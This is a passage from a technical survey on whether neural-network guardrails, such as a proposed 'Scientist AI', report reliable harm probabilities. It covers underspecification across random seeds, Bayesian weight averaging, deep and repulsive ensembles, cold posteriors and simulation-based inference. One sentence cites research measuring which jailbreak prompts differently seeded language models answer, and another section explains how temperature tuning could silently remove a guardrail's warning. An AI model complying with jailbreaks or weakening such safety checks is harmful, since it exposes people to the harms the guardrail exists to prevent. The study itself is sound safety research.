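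For neural networks, the researchers repeated the same training with small changes, usually just a new random seed. They confirmed that the networks had similar test scores, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behavior. Fifty image classifiers had an average accuracy of 75.9 percent on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

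Even on the ordinary test, where they were equally accurate, pairs of these classifiers gave different labels to 16 percent of the images on average. They disagreed on 51 percent of a set of photographs showing everyday objects in unusual settings. Thirty larger classifiers, which had first trained on a much bigger collection of images, disagreed less, on 6 percent of the ordinary test images and 25 percent of the unusual photographs.

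The medical results are closer to the case of a network that reports probabilities. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease and compared two of them. The two had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types used in training, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. Ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions gave weaker evidence, since chance could explain most of the variation between skin types. Fifteen networks with three different architectures had similar scores at predicting kidney injury, but it was unclear how much such a system relies on the timing of lab tests instead of the patient's condition.

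The researchers pretrained five copies of the language model BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 networks scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent on this task, but the correlation between their treatment of gender and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Networks could score well without relying heavily on gender stereotypes about occupations, but choosing networks by test score would not pick out those that relied on them least.

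In a mathematical analysis of a simplified network, D'Amour and colleagues also showed that a small shift in the inputs, chosen to hurt one network, could triple its error while hardly affecting another network with different random weights. An attack designed for one network may therefore fail on another.

These networks learned from fixed datasets, while a Scientist AI could generate examples for a fifth camera, or for pixelated images, if its designers thought to include them. The experiments therefore don't measure how much networks trained on a target posterior would vary. They do show that a good test score may not determine how a network behaves in important ways, even when some networks with that score behave well.

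A larger test set reduces the uncertainty from the choice of test cases, but not the uncertainty from the seed. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, studied how large a difference in score is needed to conclude that one medical-imaging method beats another. In their simulations, when scores varied between seeds by about 1 percentage point, only differences of more than about 3 points were convincing. They based the 1-point figure on studies with a few hundred cases, so it may be too high for larger datasets. Likewise, tests of one trained guardrail network are evidence about that network, so retraining it with a new seed calls for new tests.

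Research on language models gives some support to the idea that networks approach a common function. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale internal structure in four small models trained from different seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the divergence between the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in their seeds. Late in training, only the larger models grew more alike. But the models agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones, as one would expect if rare cases contribute little to the average loss. This suggests that agreement on common questions is weak evidence of agreement on unusual ones, such as whether a new chemical will poison a warm reservoir.

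## The case for averaging over weights, and the objections

When networks disagree, Bayesian deep learning averages over them instead of choosing one. Most of the evidence for and against this approach comes from networks that learn directly from observations, not from networks trained to report a target posterior.

### What a single network discards

The argument for averaging starts from underspecification, which means that many different networks fit the training data well. Wilson and Izmailov point to large connected regions of low loss that contain networks with different predictions on new inputs. Training that ends with a single network from such a region ignores this disagreement, so its predictions are too confident. For example, the probability an image classifier gives its top label is typically much higher than the fraction of top labels that are correct.

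The two weight settings from the earlier example fit the cold-water records equally well but put the chance of poisoning at 0.001 and 0.9. If the chemical poisons someone, the average of the two predictions has a logarithmic loss of 0.8, while a network picked at random has an expected loss of 3.5. If nobody is harmed, the losses are 0.6 and 1.2. An average always does at least as well as a random pick on this loss, because the logarithm is concave. It may do worse than the best network, but we can't tell from the records which one that is.

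Ordinary training often penalizes large weights, which amounts to a normal prior centered on zero. Wilson (2019), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, argues that this doesn't make the training Bayesian, since it still ends with a single setting of the weights. He adds that averaging would make little difference when the data leave only a narrow range of settings plausible.

### How to approximate the average

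Nobody can compute the integral over millions of weights exactly. The usual substitute is an average over $J$ settings:

$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}p(y\mid x,w_j)$$

The methods differ in how they choose the settings $w_j$. Several stay within one basin, a region of low loss surrounded by higher loss.

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and measures how sharply the loss curves around its weights. It then fits a normal distribution centered on those weights, wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it curves sharply. A network with a million weights has about a trillion pairwise curvatures, so practical versions keep only some of them, such as each weight's curvature with respect to itself.

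Variational inference trains the distribution directly. The common "mean-field" version gives every weight its own mean and variance and treats the weights as independent. Training adjusts this distribution $q$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The expectation is high when weights drawn from $q$ fit the data. The KL divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the prior, is subtracted from this expectation.

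Treating weights as independent can badly distort the uncertainty. Suppose two weights have normal priors with variance 1, and the data determine their sum to within about 0.1 but don't constrain their difference. In the exact posterior, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71, because one can be large if the other is small. The best independent approximation shrinks this to 0.10. It doubles the variance of the prediction on inputs like the training data, where the output depends on the sum, and makes the variance about 100 times too small on a new input where the output depends on the difference. A Laplace approximation that ignores the interaction between the weights makes the same errors.

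SWAG records a network's weights as training moves them around a basin of the loss, then fits a normal distribution to the recorded weights. This takes little more computation than ordinary training, but the distribution describes only that one basin.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces samples from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose valleys are the settings with high posterior probability. The program gives the particle a random push, follows its path for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulated path. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on 512 specialized processors. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, each sample took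 70,248 steps, and every step used the whole training set. The full run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

They ran three independent chains and found that a single chain produced nearly the full variety of predictions on most test images, but the chains differed in some of their weights. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) later found that the chains' accuracy differed by up to 8 percent on some kinds of corrupted image, so even this much computation may not have sampled the whole posterior.

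A deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of networks trained from different seeds, is a much simpler way to reach several basins. Wilson and Izmailov's MultiSWAG adds a SWAG distribution around each trained network. In their tests, they drew 20 weight settings from each distribution. Training takes no longer than for a deep ensemble, but with ten training runs, each query requires running 200 networks.

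Wilson and Izmailov compared the approaches on a small curve-fitting problem, using 200 HMC chains as the reference. A deep ensemble of fifty separately trained networks came close to the reference, including in the gaps between clusters of data. Mean-field variational inference was far too confident in the gaps, and drawing more samples from it didn't help because they all came from one basin. On heavily blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, MultiSWAG did better than deep ensembles.

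### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

Wilson and Izmailov argue that deep ensembles, which many researchers had described as an alternative to Bayesian methods, are a way of carrying out Bayesian averaging. In their view, the goal is to estimate the integral over weights accurately, which doesn't require samples from the posterior. It is better to evaluate a few good weight settings that make different predictions than many that make the same one. They add that an ensemble behaves like a posterior as data accumulate, since its members converge when only one explanation still fits.

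In *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) reply that training a plain ensemble does not make its members follow the posterior. The members differ only because of their random starting points, the noise from small batches, and the number of separate minima that training can reach. In linear regression, where the loss has a single minimum, every member ends at the same weights, so the ensemble has no spread even when there is little data.

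When there are several basins, an ensemble can also weight them wrongly. Suppose a wide basin holds 90 percent of the posterior probability and its networks estimate the chance of poisoning at 0.001. A narrow basin holds the other 10 percent, and its networks estimate 0.9. The posterior average is about 0.09. The ensemble's average is about 0.45 if training ends in each basin equally often, and about 0.001 if training almost never finds the narrow basin.

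D'Angelo and Fortuin's remedy is to train the members together and push them apart. The update for member $i$ is

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\epsilon\left[\nabla_{w_i}\ln p(w_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $k$ measures how close two members are. The gradient of the posterior pulls each member toward a better fit, and the other term pushes it away from its neighbors. They show that the members' distribution converges to the posterior as their number grows to infinity.

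Pushing the members' weights apart may achieve little, because very different weights can produce the same outputs. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tested a version that pushes apart the members' outputs on training inputs. On a curve-fitting problem, this version closely matched HMC, while plain ensembles missed much of the uncertainty between clusters of data. But Wilson and Izmailov had found that a plain ensemble captured that uncertainty on a similar problem, so a method's success on one problem is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

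The results on images were mixed. For networks trained on pictures of clothing, D'Angelo and Fortuin measured how well uncertainty separated clothing from handwritten digits, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the networks' outputs apart raised the score from 0.958 to 0.971. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, doing so lowered the score from 0.843 to about 0.79.

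Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues had earlier proposed changing the penalty instead, in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020). They draw a random "anchor" from the prior for each ensemble member and penalize the member for moving away from it, whereas ordinary training would pull every member toward zero. The anchors keep the members apart where the data are weak.

With normal distributions, one can calculate how closely an anchored ensemble matches the posterior. For a single weight with prior variance 1 and data as informative as the prior, the exact posterior variance is 0.5, but the ensemble's is the square of that, 0.25. Drawing the anchors with variance 2 would fix this, but choosing that value requires knowing how informative the data are about each weight, which is impractical for a large network. If the data contain no information about the weight, both variances are 1 and the ensemble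 is exact. Anchored ensembles are therefore more reliable for weights that affect only unfamiliar inputs.

Pearce and colleagues trained networks on images of clothing, then showed them handwritten digits and counted how often the networks gave at least 90 percent probability to some type of clothing. A single network did so 16 percent of the time, five networks with the ordinary penalty 7 percent, and five anchored networks 4 percent.

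The most recent comparison, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026), tested seven practical methods on three image datasets. Ensembles with repulsion, which push several networks apart, did best overall and often matched or beat ordinary training, while the variational methods did worst. But an ensemble's spread isn't necessarily a posterior probability, even if the ensemble scores well on tests. For example, if 2 of 10 members estimate a high risk, the posterior probability of a high risk may not be 20 percent.

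### Cold posteriors

The case for approximating the posterior assumes that the exact posterior predicts well. In 2020, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that it often doesn't. They introduced a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

At $T=1$, this is the ordinary weight posterior. Lower temperatures make it "colder", concentrating it on the best-fitting weight settings. At $T=0.1$, every observation counts as if it had been seen ten times.

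Wenzel and colleagues tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on film reviews. Averaging over the ordinary posterior ($T=1$) gave worse predictions than a single network trained in the usual way. Lowering the temperature improved the averaged predictions greatly. On the images, averaging at temperatures as low as 0.0001 beat both the ordinary posterior and the single network. On the film reviews, the best range was roughly 0.01 to 0.2.

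Faulty sampling was an obvious possible cause, because they used small batches of data and left out HMC's correction step. To test this, they generated artificial data from a known prior and model, for which theory guarantees that $T=1$ is best. Their sampler gave the right result and agreed closely with HMC. Changing the batch size in the original experiment didn't remove the effect. They concluded that the prior was probably part of the problem.

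In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues disputed the finding with their HMC samples. On the film reviews, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried and beat a deep ensemble. They traced most of the effect on images to data augmentation, which means training on flipped and shifted copies of each photograph. The copies provide extra evidence, which the standard formula leaves out, so some cooling may be reasonable. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared.

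*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reported that accounting for data augmentation didn't remove the cold posterior effect in every model, and judged the effect still not fully explained. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) proposed a way to choose the temperature from the data without repeating the sampling at many values. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that colder posteriors were also associated with better performance in networks learning to play simple video games.

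Cheng and colleagues left out data augmentation and varied the temperature from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The effect of cooling was strong for mean-field variational inference, varied for the Laplace approximation, and weak for ensembles with repulsion. This suggests that cooling partly corrects errors in the approximation. In the example with two weights, the independent approximation doubled the variance on familiar inputs, and a temperature of 0.5 would correct that. But it would also halve the variance on the new input, which was already about 100 times too small.

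Cooling could seriously weaken a guardrail. Suppose weight settings with a total posterior probability of 20 percent predict a 0.9 chance of poisoning, and the rest predict 0.001. The average prediction is 0.18. If each group acts like a single setting, the odds against the first group rise from 4 to 1 at $T=1$ to about a million to 1 at $T=0.1$, and the average falls to 0.001. Someone who tuned the temperature for the best score on common questions could remove the warning without noticing.

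### Arbitrary priors

People rarely have beliefs about individual weights, so they usually choose a normal prior for convenience. Wenzel and colleagues tested this choice by drawing untrained image classifiers from the prior. A typical draw assigned nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph to the same few classes, which almost no one believes about photographs. Making the prior wider or narrower didn't remove the cold posterior effect.

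Wilson answers that the prior over functions matters, and that it depends on the architecture as well as the weights. A network built for images treats similar images similarly even with random weights. Wilson and Izmailov cite an experiment in which passing CIFAR-10 photographs through an untrained network raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 54 to 71 percent. Wilson also argues that refusing to average because the prior is imperfect means relying on a single setting of the weights, which is usually a worse assumption.

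Test scores suggest that the exact shape of the prior often matters little. Using HMC with three different priors, Izmailov and colleagues found accuracies between 86.3 and 86.9 percent on film reviews. Cheng and colleagues compared four priors across their seven methods and also found small differences, though they caution that more carefully designed priors might matter more. But these tests used inputs like the training data, where plenty of evidence limits the prior's influence, and the prior can determine the answer on an unfamiliar input.

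### Inputs unlike the training data

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested their HMC samples on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, where the samples did worse than every other method in the comparison. Researchers had often recommended Bayesian averaging especially for unfamiliar inputs like these. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average over HMC samples was right 44 percent of the time, against 69 percent for a single network with ordinary training. On clean photographs, the HMC average beat the single network by more than 5 percentage points.

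Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explained why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which has a value of zero. A weight that multiplies such a pixel doesn't affect the fit, so its posterior equals its prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes that weight to zero, but HMC draws it at random from the prior.

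If noise raises 100 of these pixels to a brightness of 0.5 and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the input to each unit in the next layer shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. In the network with ordinary training, it hardly shifts. Averaging doesn't cancel the random shifts, because the later layers are nonlinear. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any weighted sum of inputs that stays constant throughout the training data.

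This also explains why deep ensembles do better on corrupted images. Their members come from ordinary training, so the black pixels don't affect their predictions. With one type of network and prior, HMC did no better than guessing on digits with added fog, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90 percent. Cooling the posterior helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average. A new prior, which keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs never vary, made HMC competitive with ensembles on many but not all tests. HMC requires so much computation that these experiments were limited to small networks.

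A network should ignore a corner pixel that is always black, but it should not ignore the reservoir's temperature just because the temperature never varied in the records. Suppose every record comes from water at 10 degrees and the network's input is the difference from 10 degrees, so that this input is always zero. Ordinary training with the usual penalty would set the input's weight to zero, and the network would give the same answer for warm water as for cold. Every member of a deep ensemble would do the same, and their agreement would look like confidence. The new prior would also keep this weight close to zero. An exact posterior under the usual prior, or an anchored ensemble, would leave the weight uncertain, so the answers for warm water would spread out.

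A network's uncertainty can still be useful when its accuracy on strange inputs is low. In the 2021 tests, HMC was slightly better than a deep ensemble at recognizing that an image came from a different dataset. A guardrail could use such a signal to block an action even when it can't predict the result. But the spread of predictions for warm water comes from an arbitrary prior over weights, and nothing ensures that it is as wide as the town's real doubt about the chemical.

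### Errors that every plausible network shares

Another objection applies even if sampling is perfect. Networks often learn spurious correlations, patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. If nearly all the weight settings that fit well rely on the same pattern, so does the average over them. Suppose every recorded harmless batch of a chemical came in a blue drum and every toxic batch in a red one. Networks that judge by the color fit these records perfectly. If those networks hold 99 percent of the posterior probability and give a toxic batch in a blue drum a 0.001 chance of causing harm, the average can't exceed about 0.011, whatever the other networks predict. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that HMC also did poorly on data with spurious correlations.

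A large ensemble of ordinary networks would probably have much the same faults as a posterior based on the same architecture and prior, so exact Bayesian inference might improve little on the ensemble. One reply is that approximating the posterior well might take a huge ensemble, and a better algorithm could do it with less computation. An explicitly Bayesian method might also be easier to prove things about, or have a prior that people can read and change. A readable prior would help most with spurious correlations, since someone could lower the probability of theories that predict a chemical's properties from its drum. That benefit would come from writing theories out, as Scientist AI is meant to do, rather than from averaging over weights.

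## How differently networks from different seeds behave

Averaging over networks changes nothing if they all give the same answers, and it can't correct an error that they all make. The value of adding networks therefore depends on functional diversity, the degree to which their outputs differ. Researchers have measured it mostly in image classifiers and language models, where training several copies takes little more than time and computing power.

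### Measures of diversity

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the fraction of questions on which two networks give different answers. Accuracy constrains it only loosely. Suppose two networks each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If both get a question wrong, they must have given the same answer, so the disagreement rate depends on how many errors they share:

| Questions both get wrong | Disagreement rate | Correlation of errors | Errors of the first network that disagreement reveals |
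|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.44 | 5 of 10 |
| 1 | 18% | 0 | 9 of 10 |
| 0 | 20% | −0.11 | 10 of 10 |

In the third row, each network is wrong 10% of the time and both are wrong at once 1% of the time, which is what independent errors would produce.

Counting answers discards too much information when networks output probabilities. The two reservoir networks, with outputs of 0.44 and 0.002, both count as "no" at a cutoff of one half. The Jensen-Shannon divergence uses the full outputs. It is the disagreement part of the entropy formula for Bayesian networks, with equal weight on each member, and equals the average KL divergence from each member's output to the ensemble's average. For the reservoir networks it is 0.26 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two networks.

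### Separate runs and samples around one run

Many approximations to the weight posterior explore weight settings near a single trained network. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, asked whether this produces networks as different as separate training runs do. They trained image classifiers from several random starting points, then drew more weight settings around individual runs in four ways. They stepped in random directions, randomly switched off units, and sampled from two normal distributions fitted to the weights from the last stretch of training. One distribution treated every weight as independent, and the other kept the main directions in which the weights had moved together.

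Less accurate networks disagree more just because they make more mistakes, so Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement rate by the error rate and plotted the result against accuracy. Networks sampled around a single training run became more diverse mainly by becoming less accurate, while networks from separate runs were both accurate and diverse. The gap was wider on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

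They also showed house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include no digits. Disagreement among five separate runs, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, was 0.384. It was 0.155 for random directions, 0.153 for snapshots from a single run, 0.087 for the normal distribution with the main directions, and 0.034 for the normal distribution with independent weights, which is less than a tenth of the disagreement among separate runs.

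A seed fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Fort and colleagues varied the two separately and found that the initial weights contributed more to diversity among the networks. Even with both held fixed, two runs on graphics processors ended with different predictions because of small variations in the arithmetic, so repeating a seed doesn't always reproduce a network.

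### Equal on the test, different on new sentences

Separate training runs can produce networks that differ widely where the training data don't determine the answer. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 networks from the same pretrained copy of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. All 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test questions.

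The researchers then tested the networks on sentences where a common shortcut fails, namely assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent across the networks and averaged 19 percent. A majority vote would not have helped much, because with an average of 19 percent, more than half of the networks can be right on at most 38 percent of the questions.

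Networks from different seeds varied widely on one unfamiliar construction, but they almost always failed on another, the passive. No network scored above 4 percent on pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

The networks shared many errors even on the ordinary test. Pairs of networks disagreed on 6.9 percent of the questions, but would have disagreed on about 28 percent if their errors had been independent. All 100 networks got the same 526 questions wrong, about a third of each network's errors. McCoy and colleagues note that some of these questions had doubtful labels, but others required counting or basic knowledge of the world.

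Differences in networks' test scores should be interpreted more cautiously than differences in their answers, because scores depend partly on which questions are in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 runs for each of two sizes of BERT, trained to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was only 0.21. Most of the apparent variation in quality therefore came from the choice of test questions. For the larger model, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences in quality.

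### The objection that one larger network does as well

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that disagreement among image classifiers in an ensemble mostly duplicates what each network's own uncertainty already indicates about whether an input is unfamiliar. The networks disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but each was also more uncertain by itself. Among images with the same average single-network uncertainty, the networks disagreed by almost the same amount on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

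Abe and colleagues then asked what disagreement measures. The squared error of the averaged output is lower than the members' average squared error by the variance of their outputs. The reservoir networks' outputs have a variance of 0.048, so averaging them lowers the error by 0.048 whether or not the chemical poisons someone. The error falls from 0.655 to 0.607 if it does, and from 0.097 to 0.049 if it doesn't.

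A larger network also reduces error, and it did so on much the same images as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four medium-sized networks with one wider network of nearly equal overall performance. Image by image, the improvements from ensembling and from widening the network had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected set. Ensembles showed the same relation between accuracy on ordinary data and on shifted data as single networks, even when they combined different architectures.

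This weakens the case for ensembles as a special source of safety. Abe and colleagues still recommend them as a reliable way to improve a network, and matching an ensemble's performance with a single larger network can take some trial and error. But their results give little reason to expect an ensemble's networks to disagree on inputs where all of them are confident. A warning from other networks would be most valuable on such inputs, for example when a guardrail network confidently outputs 0.002 for the reservoir.

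### Language models from several seeds

Training a large language model takes so much computation that developers rarely repeat a run, so researchers have built families of smaller models to compare seeds. An early one, MultiBERTs, contains 25 versions of BERT, each trained from a different seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended an existing series to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

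Across seeds, runs in this family had similar average scores but often answered individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, it settled at about 0.5. If there were four equally common answers, two runs with that kappa would give the same answer to about 62 percent of questions. Two of the 410-million-weight runs had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually poor scores. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that the output probabilities of these two runs also differed greatly from those of the others, so comparing outputs can reveal a failed run.

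Networks trained from different seeds don't always become more alike as their scores improve. In the same family, Fehlauer and colleagues found that the models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then diverged sharply as they learned to use context, even though their loss kept falling. On rare words, they differed more at the end of training than at the start.

Similar results appear in larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes models with 3 billion weights trained from three seeds. Their average scores were within 0.5 points of each other, but an extra training phase changed scores on a grammar test by between −0.3 and +0.9 points, depending on the seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared which harmful prompts different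 models answer. The correlation was 0.98 between models that shared a pretraining run, but only 0.81 between models with different pretraining seeds and the same data and safety training.

### Whether diversity shrinks with scale

If larger networks all approached the same function, the choice of seed would matter less and less. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how quickly this happens. They divide the avoidable part of a model's loss into two pieces:

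$$\underbrace{\bar L-E}_{\text{avoidable loss}}=\underbrace{\bar L-L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{spread}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{ens}}-E}_{\text{what remains}}$$

Here $\bar L$ is the members' average loss, $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of their combined prediction, and $E$ is the lowest loss any predictor could reach. The spread is the part that combining the members removes. Comparing the members cannot reveal the rest, which includes every error they share.

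Across several families of models, the spread shrank as $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $\gamma$ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. Making the models ten times larger therefore reduces the spread by only 17 to 37 percent. The remaining loss shrank faster. In one family with separate seeds, the spread falls by about 31 percent and the remaining loss by about 42 percent when the models are ten times larger. Disagreement thus accounts for a growing share of the avoidable error as models grow, although the size of that share depends on $E$, which is hard to estimate.

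Contrary to Abe and colleagues, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that, if the trends continue, several models will beyond some size do better than a single model with the same total number of weights. On ordinary text, most of their ensembles still did worse than the larger model, but the gap generally narrowed with scale. On specialized material such as chess games and chemical formulas, the spread was sometimes several times greater, and some ensembles did better than the larger model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) supports their conclusion for a fixed supply of text. With enough computation, the loss approached a lower limit from adding seeds than from enlarging one model. That advantage may be smaller when a computer can generate new training examples, as it could for a target posterior.

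Models that share part of their training differ less than models trained separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models that shared the first part of a training run and then split. By their fitted formula, models that split halfway through training have about 63 percent less spread than fully separate runs would. An ensemble built from one pretrained model may therefore understate how much a new pretraining run would change the answers.

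### Far apart in weights, close in function

None of these measures compares weights, because the distance between two networks' weights is a poor measure of how differently they behave. For example, the small network used earlier to illustrate swapped units, with the score $z=3\max(0,\,2x)-4\max(0,\,x-1)$, has weights (2, 0, 3) for the first unit and (1, −1, −4) for the second, where the middle number is an offset. Swapping the units leaves the outputs unchanged, but the cosine between the lists of six weights before and after the swap is −0.65, on a scale from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones.

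Averaging the two sets of weights makes both units (1.5, −0.5, −0.5), so the new network computes $-\max(0,\,1.5x-0.5)$. At $x=1$, each original network outputs 0.998 and the new one outputs 0.27. Averaging the outputs of the two original networks would have left 0.998 unchanged. The usual measure of this effect is the barrier, the largest rise in loss along the straight line between two weight settings:

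$$B=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\big[L(\alpha w_1+(1-\alpha)w_2)-\alpha L(w_1)-(1-\alpha)L(w_2)\big]$$

Undoing the swap removes the barrier in this example. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) found reorderings of the units that brought separately trained image classifiers into nearly the same basin. They also give a counterexample to the idea that reordering always leaves just one basin.

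Reordering is often not enough for transformers. Their layers pass information through a shared list of numbers, and one can rotate that list like a set of coordinates if one also rotates the weights that read from it and write to it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports low or zero barriers between separately trained GPT-2 models after allowing for such changes. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) nearly eliminated the barrier between models with 160 million weights and left only small barriers between models with billions.

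Large distances can also arise from training only a few added weights. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) studied networks that predict brain activity. The weight changes learned from two seeds pointed in almost unrelated directions (cosine 0.026), but the resulting changes in the predictions had a correlation of 0.93.

A low barrier still doesn't prove that two networks behave alike. Fort and colleagues followed a curved path of nearly constant loss between two trained networks and found that the predictions changed along it. A high barrier can, however, reflect a difference in behavior. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, drew straight lines between some of the 100 networks from the sentence experiment. Barriers were low between networks that relied on the word-overlap shortcut and between networks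 that resisted it, but the loss on ordinary questions rose sharply between the two groups. These networks all started from the same copy of BERT, so reordered units probably don't explain the high barriers.

### From ordinary questions to rare ones

If two networks are meant to report the same target posterior but answer a question differently, at least one answer is wrong. For example, if they output 0.44 and 0.002, one of them must be off by at least 0.219, whatever the target is. Networks that agree can still be wrong, because they may share an error.

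The 100 BERT networks illustrate why agreement on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how networks will behave on rare ones. Their agreement on the ordinary test was 93.1 percent, but they varied widely on sentences with swapped subjects and all failed on passive sentences.

This affects how much protection a small ensemble gives. If each network has an independent 19 percent chance of getting a dangerous case right, as on the average swap, at least one of five networks will be right about 65 percent of the time. If the chance is 1 percent, as on the passive sentences, that falls to about 5 percent. Nobody could have told from the ordinary test which chance applied.

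Researchers can, however, measure disagreement on rare questions without knowing the right answers. They could run five guardrail networks on a million questions about possible harms, find the ones where the outputs differ most, and use more computation on those. This search could find the warm-water question if one network output 0.44 and the others 0.002. If all five networks had missed theory B, the search would not find the question.

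## Tests on networks trained to output posteriors

Image classifiers and ordinary language models learn from observations, so when they disagree, they may reflect rival hypotheses about the world. Simulation-based inference is closer to the Scientist AI proposal because it trains a network to output a posterior already determined by a prior and a simulator. The simulator also supplies the true answers needed to check the network's output.

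### Learning from a simulator

One standard simulator takes two parameters, an infection rate and a recovery rate, and models the spread of a disease over a 50-by-50 grid. The task is to work out which rates probably produced a given grid.

Neural posterior estimation does this by amortized inference. A computer draws parameters $\theta_i$ from the prior, runs the simulator to get data $x_i$, and repeats this $N$ times. The network takes the data and outputs a probability density over the parameters, with the loss

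$$L(w)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_w(\theta_i\mid x_i)$$

Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (*Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, 2025) point out that with unlimited simulations this loss equals the average KL divergence between the true posterior and the network's posterior, plus a constant. The exact posterior is therefore the best possible output for any data the simulator can produce.

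Neural ratio estimation also estimates the posterior, using a classifier trained to tell real pairs of parameters and data from pairs shuffled between simulations. If the best possible classifier gives a pair a 0.8 probability of being real, the odds are 4 to 1, and the posterior density at those parameters is four times the prior density.

### Coverage and calibration

To check a trained network, researchers run new simulations and compute a 95 percent region for each, the smallest set of parameter values to which the network assigns 95 percent probability. Expected coverage is the fraction of these regions that contain the parameters the simulator used.

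Suppose a network's 95% regions contain the truth in 800 of 1,000 new simulations. A calibrated network would average 950, with a standard deviation of about 7, so this network is clearly overconfident, and its regions miss the truth four times as often as they should.

Different errors can produce the same coverage. If the true posterior is a normal distribution, 95 percent intervals could have 80 percent coverage because the network's distributions are centered correctly but only about 65 percent as wide as they should be, or because they have the right width but are off-center by 1.1 standard deviations. The network could also be perfect on 84 percent of datasets and miss the truth completely on the other 16 percent.

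The first fault is easy to repair. The network's 99.7 percent regions would contain the truth 95 percent of the time, so one can report those as 95 percent regions. But if the network misses completely on 16 percent of datasets, even its 99.7 percent regions would contain the truth only about 84 percent of the time.

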